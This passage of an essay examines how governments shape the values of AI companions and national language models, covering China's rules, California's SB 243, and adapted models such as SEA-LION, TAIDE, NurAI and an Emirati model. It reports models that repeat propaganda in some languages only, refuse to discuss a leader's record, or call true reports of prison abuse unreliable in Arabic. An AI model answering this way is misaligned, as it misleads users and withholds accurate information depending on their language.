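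These provisions could reduce exposure to any companion's values, whoever made it. Other provisions concern the values themselves. Content must not violate core socialist values or promote "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. Training data must also conform to core socialist values. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) reports that the draft, which was open for consultation until January, also called for training data to reflect traditional Chinese culture. The final article on training data omits this.

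The government is willing to let children use some companions. Article 6 of the rules, in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), encourages companies to expand the use of companions in spreading culture and caring for children. A companion that tells a nine-year-old approved stories about national heroes would fit that aim, provided it doesn't pose as a family member.

The rules exclude learning and question-answering services without continuing emotional interaction. A homework assistant is therefore exempt from the restrictions on companions, though the 2023 regulation still applies to it. If most influence comes from occasional advice rather than friendship, the new protections for minors will miss a lot of it.

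### Limits on companions in Western countries

Western lawmakers have also restricted companions for minors, but to address different harms. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to tell known minors that they are talking to an AI and, by default, to remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and take steps to keep sexual material from minors. In October 2025, two American senators proposed a national ban on offering AI companions to minors, and Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18.

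California's law resembles China's rules most closely on dependence, but it doesn't resemble them on values. It doesn't state whether a companion chatbot should favour independence or family duty, or what it should tell a child about history. US constitutional protection of free speech would make such a requirement very hard to defend in court. A Western companion could therefore comply with every rule on breaks and sexual content and still give a fourteen-year-old the same individualist advice each evening.

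Colville and colleagues recommend a different kind of rule for the European Union, one requiring companies to disclose prominently which original model they use. The EU's AI Act focuses mainly on telling people that they are dealing with an AI, and a company can put its own brand on a Chinese model without naming it. Disclosure would help schools choose what to buy and let researchers know which model they were testing. It would probably help individual pupils less, since warnings about a writing assistant's bias did not stop it from shifting people's opinions.

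### Do national models carry local values?

Governments can also pay for a model of their own. Few can afford to train a leading one from scratch, so most projects take an existing foreign model and train it further on local text. This can improve the model's command of the language and its accuracy about the country, and it can shift the values reflected in its answers. Gains in language and accuracy don't guarantee a shift in values. A model could write elegant Malay and give the correct date of every festival while offering much the same advice as before.

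Taiwan's TAIDE is an early example. According to Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024), its developers started with Meta's Llama and limited the additional Chinese text to local sources, such as Taiwanese newspapers, universities and government documents. This should help keep out Beijing's vocabulary, but it seems less likely to remove moral leanings that came from Llama, because the developers didn't choose these texts for their views on subjects such as family life.

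Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, is intended to make the region less dependent on models that overlook it, but one version is built on Qwen, a model trained by the Chinese company Alibaba. Colville and colleagues tested a Singaporean government-backed model trained on Qwen3, a description that fits this version. The model repeated Chinese propaganda in some languages but not in others. Extra training had evidently not removed all of the original slant, and a developer who checked only one language could easily have missed what remained.

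The result doesn't show whether the model reflects Singaporean values, because the questions were about subjects that are sensitive in Beijing. The model may be excellent on local food, law and how to address an older relative. A proper test would give SEA-LION and the original Qwen the same dilemmas about family, religion and work in English, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil, then compare their answers with those of Singaporeans from each community. SEA-LION also has versions based on Google's Gemma. If those gave noticeably different advice from the Qwen version, the foreign base would still matter more than the local training.

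The Japanese company Abeja, which has received a government grant to develop models, built another adapted model on Qwen2.5. When Colville and colleagues asked it in Japanese about abuses in Xinjiang, it said in one answer that Alibaba Cloud had developed it and that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. It described the disputed Senkaku Islands as controlled by Japan when the question used only the Japanese name, but as Chinese territory when the researchers added the Chinese name.

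NurAI, a Malaysian model for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia, is built on DeepSeek. Some of its answers express local religious values. When asked in Malay and Indonesian about the two countries' stance on gay and transgender rights, it urged gay and transgender people to "turn towards Allah", while its English answer emphasised the community's suffering. But when asked in Malay about supporting Taiwan's democracy, it replied that this would conflict with an Islamic perspective that recognises the One-China principle. The model kept Beijing's position despite its local training, and presented it as a religious one. A devout teenager might find that more convincing than the same position stated by China's foreign ministry.

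Peking University has applied the same idea to a single institution. Jiang and Zheng describe models that run on the university's own systems and are trained on its academic resources and political education materials. They present these models as an answer to the unpredictable values of general-purpose models, but give no evidence that students who use them think differently. The university could test this by giving a random group of students early access and comparing their views with those of students still waiting.

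### Who should choose the values?

Defenders of cultural security reasonably point out that every society raises its children with some values, through families, schools, religion and stories, and that no model is neutral. If a government does nothing, its teenagers get whatever values web text and company policy produced in the most popular chatbot. Parents in Jakarta or Nairobi had no say in those values, and they can't vote out a company in California or Hangzhou. Small language communities have even more to lose, because a model that handles their language badly gives children a reason to stop using that language.

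This argument doesn't depend on proof that chatbots change values. Governments set school curricula without first testing every textbook in an experiment, and if they wait for certainty about chatbots, a generation could grow up with the technology before they act. A defender can also point out that supporting a local model gives people another option without removing any existing ones.

Critics reply that the same argument can justify almost any censorship, because a government could also call a foreign report on prison abuse a threat to national culture. Colville and colleagues give several examples of governments or companies using adapted models to censor, including two in which the censorship did not protect a language, a festival or a way of life. Indian models built on DeepSeek refused to discuss Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. A model from a university in the United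 Arab Emirates, built on Qwen2.5, described abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen when asked in English, but called the same information unreliable when asked in Arabic.

The argument also tends to assume that a country has one culture. Sample test questions that accompany China's safety standard include one, under the heading of separatism, about foreign-backed efforts to preserve Uyghur culture. In this case, the state treats a minority's attempt to keep its own culture as a possible threat to cultural security. Families within the majority also disagree with each other. If a model told every Indian student to obey her parents because most Indians in a survey favoured obedience, it would impose that view on a girl whose parents might want her to choose for herself.

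Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, education should develop respect for a child's cultural identity, language and values, and for the national values of the country where she lives. Children also have the right to seek information "regardless of frontiers", and minority children have the right to enjoy their own culture. A government that cites the provision on education to justify its model still has to respect both of these rights.

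The strength of the case for protection should therefore depend on the child's age and on what the state does. Few people object when parents stop a five-year-old's toy from talking to her about sovereignty. It is harder to justify preventing a seventeen-year-old, who will soon vote, from reading a foreign account of her own government. If the state pays for a better Tamil or Malay model, she is still free to ask another one, but blocking the others or training the local one to call true reports unreliable takes that freedom away.
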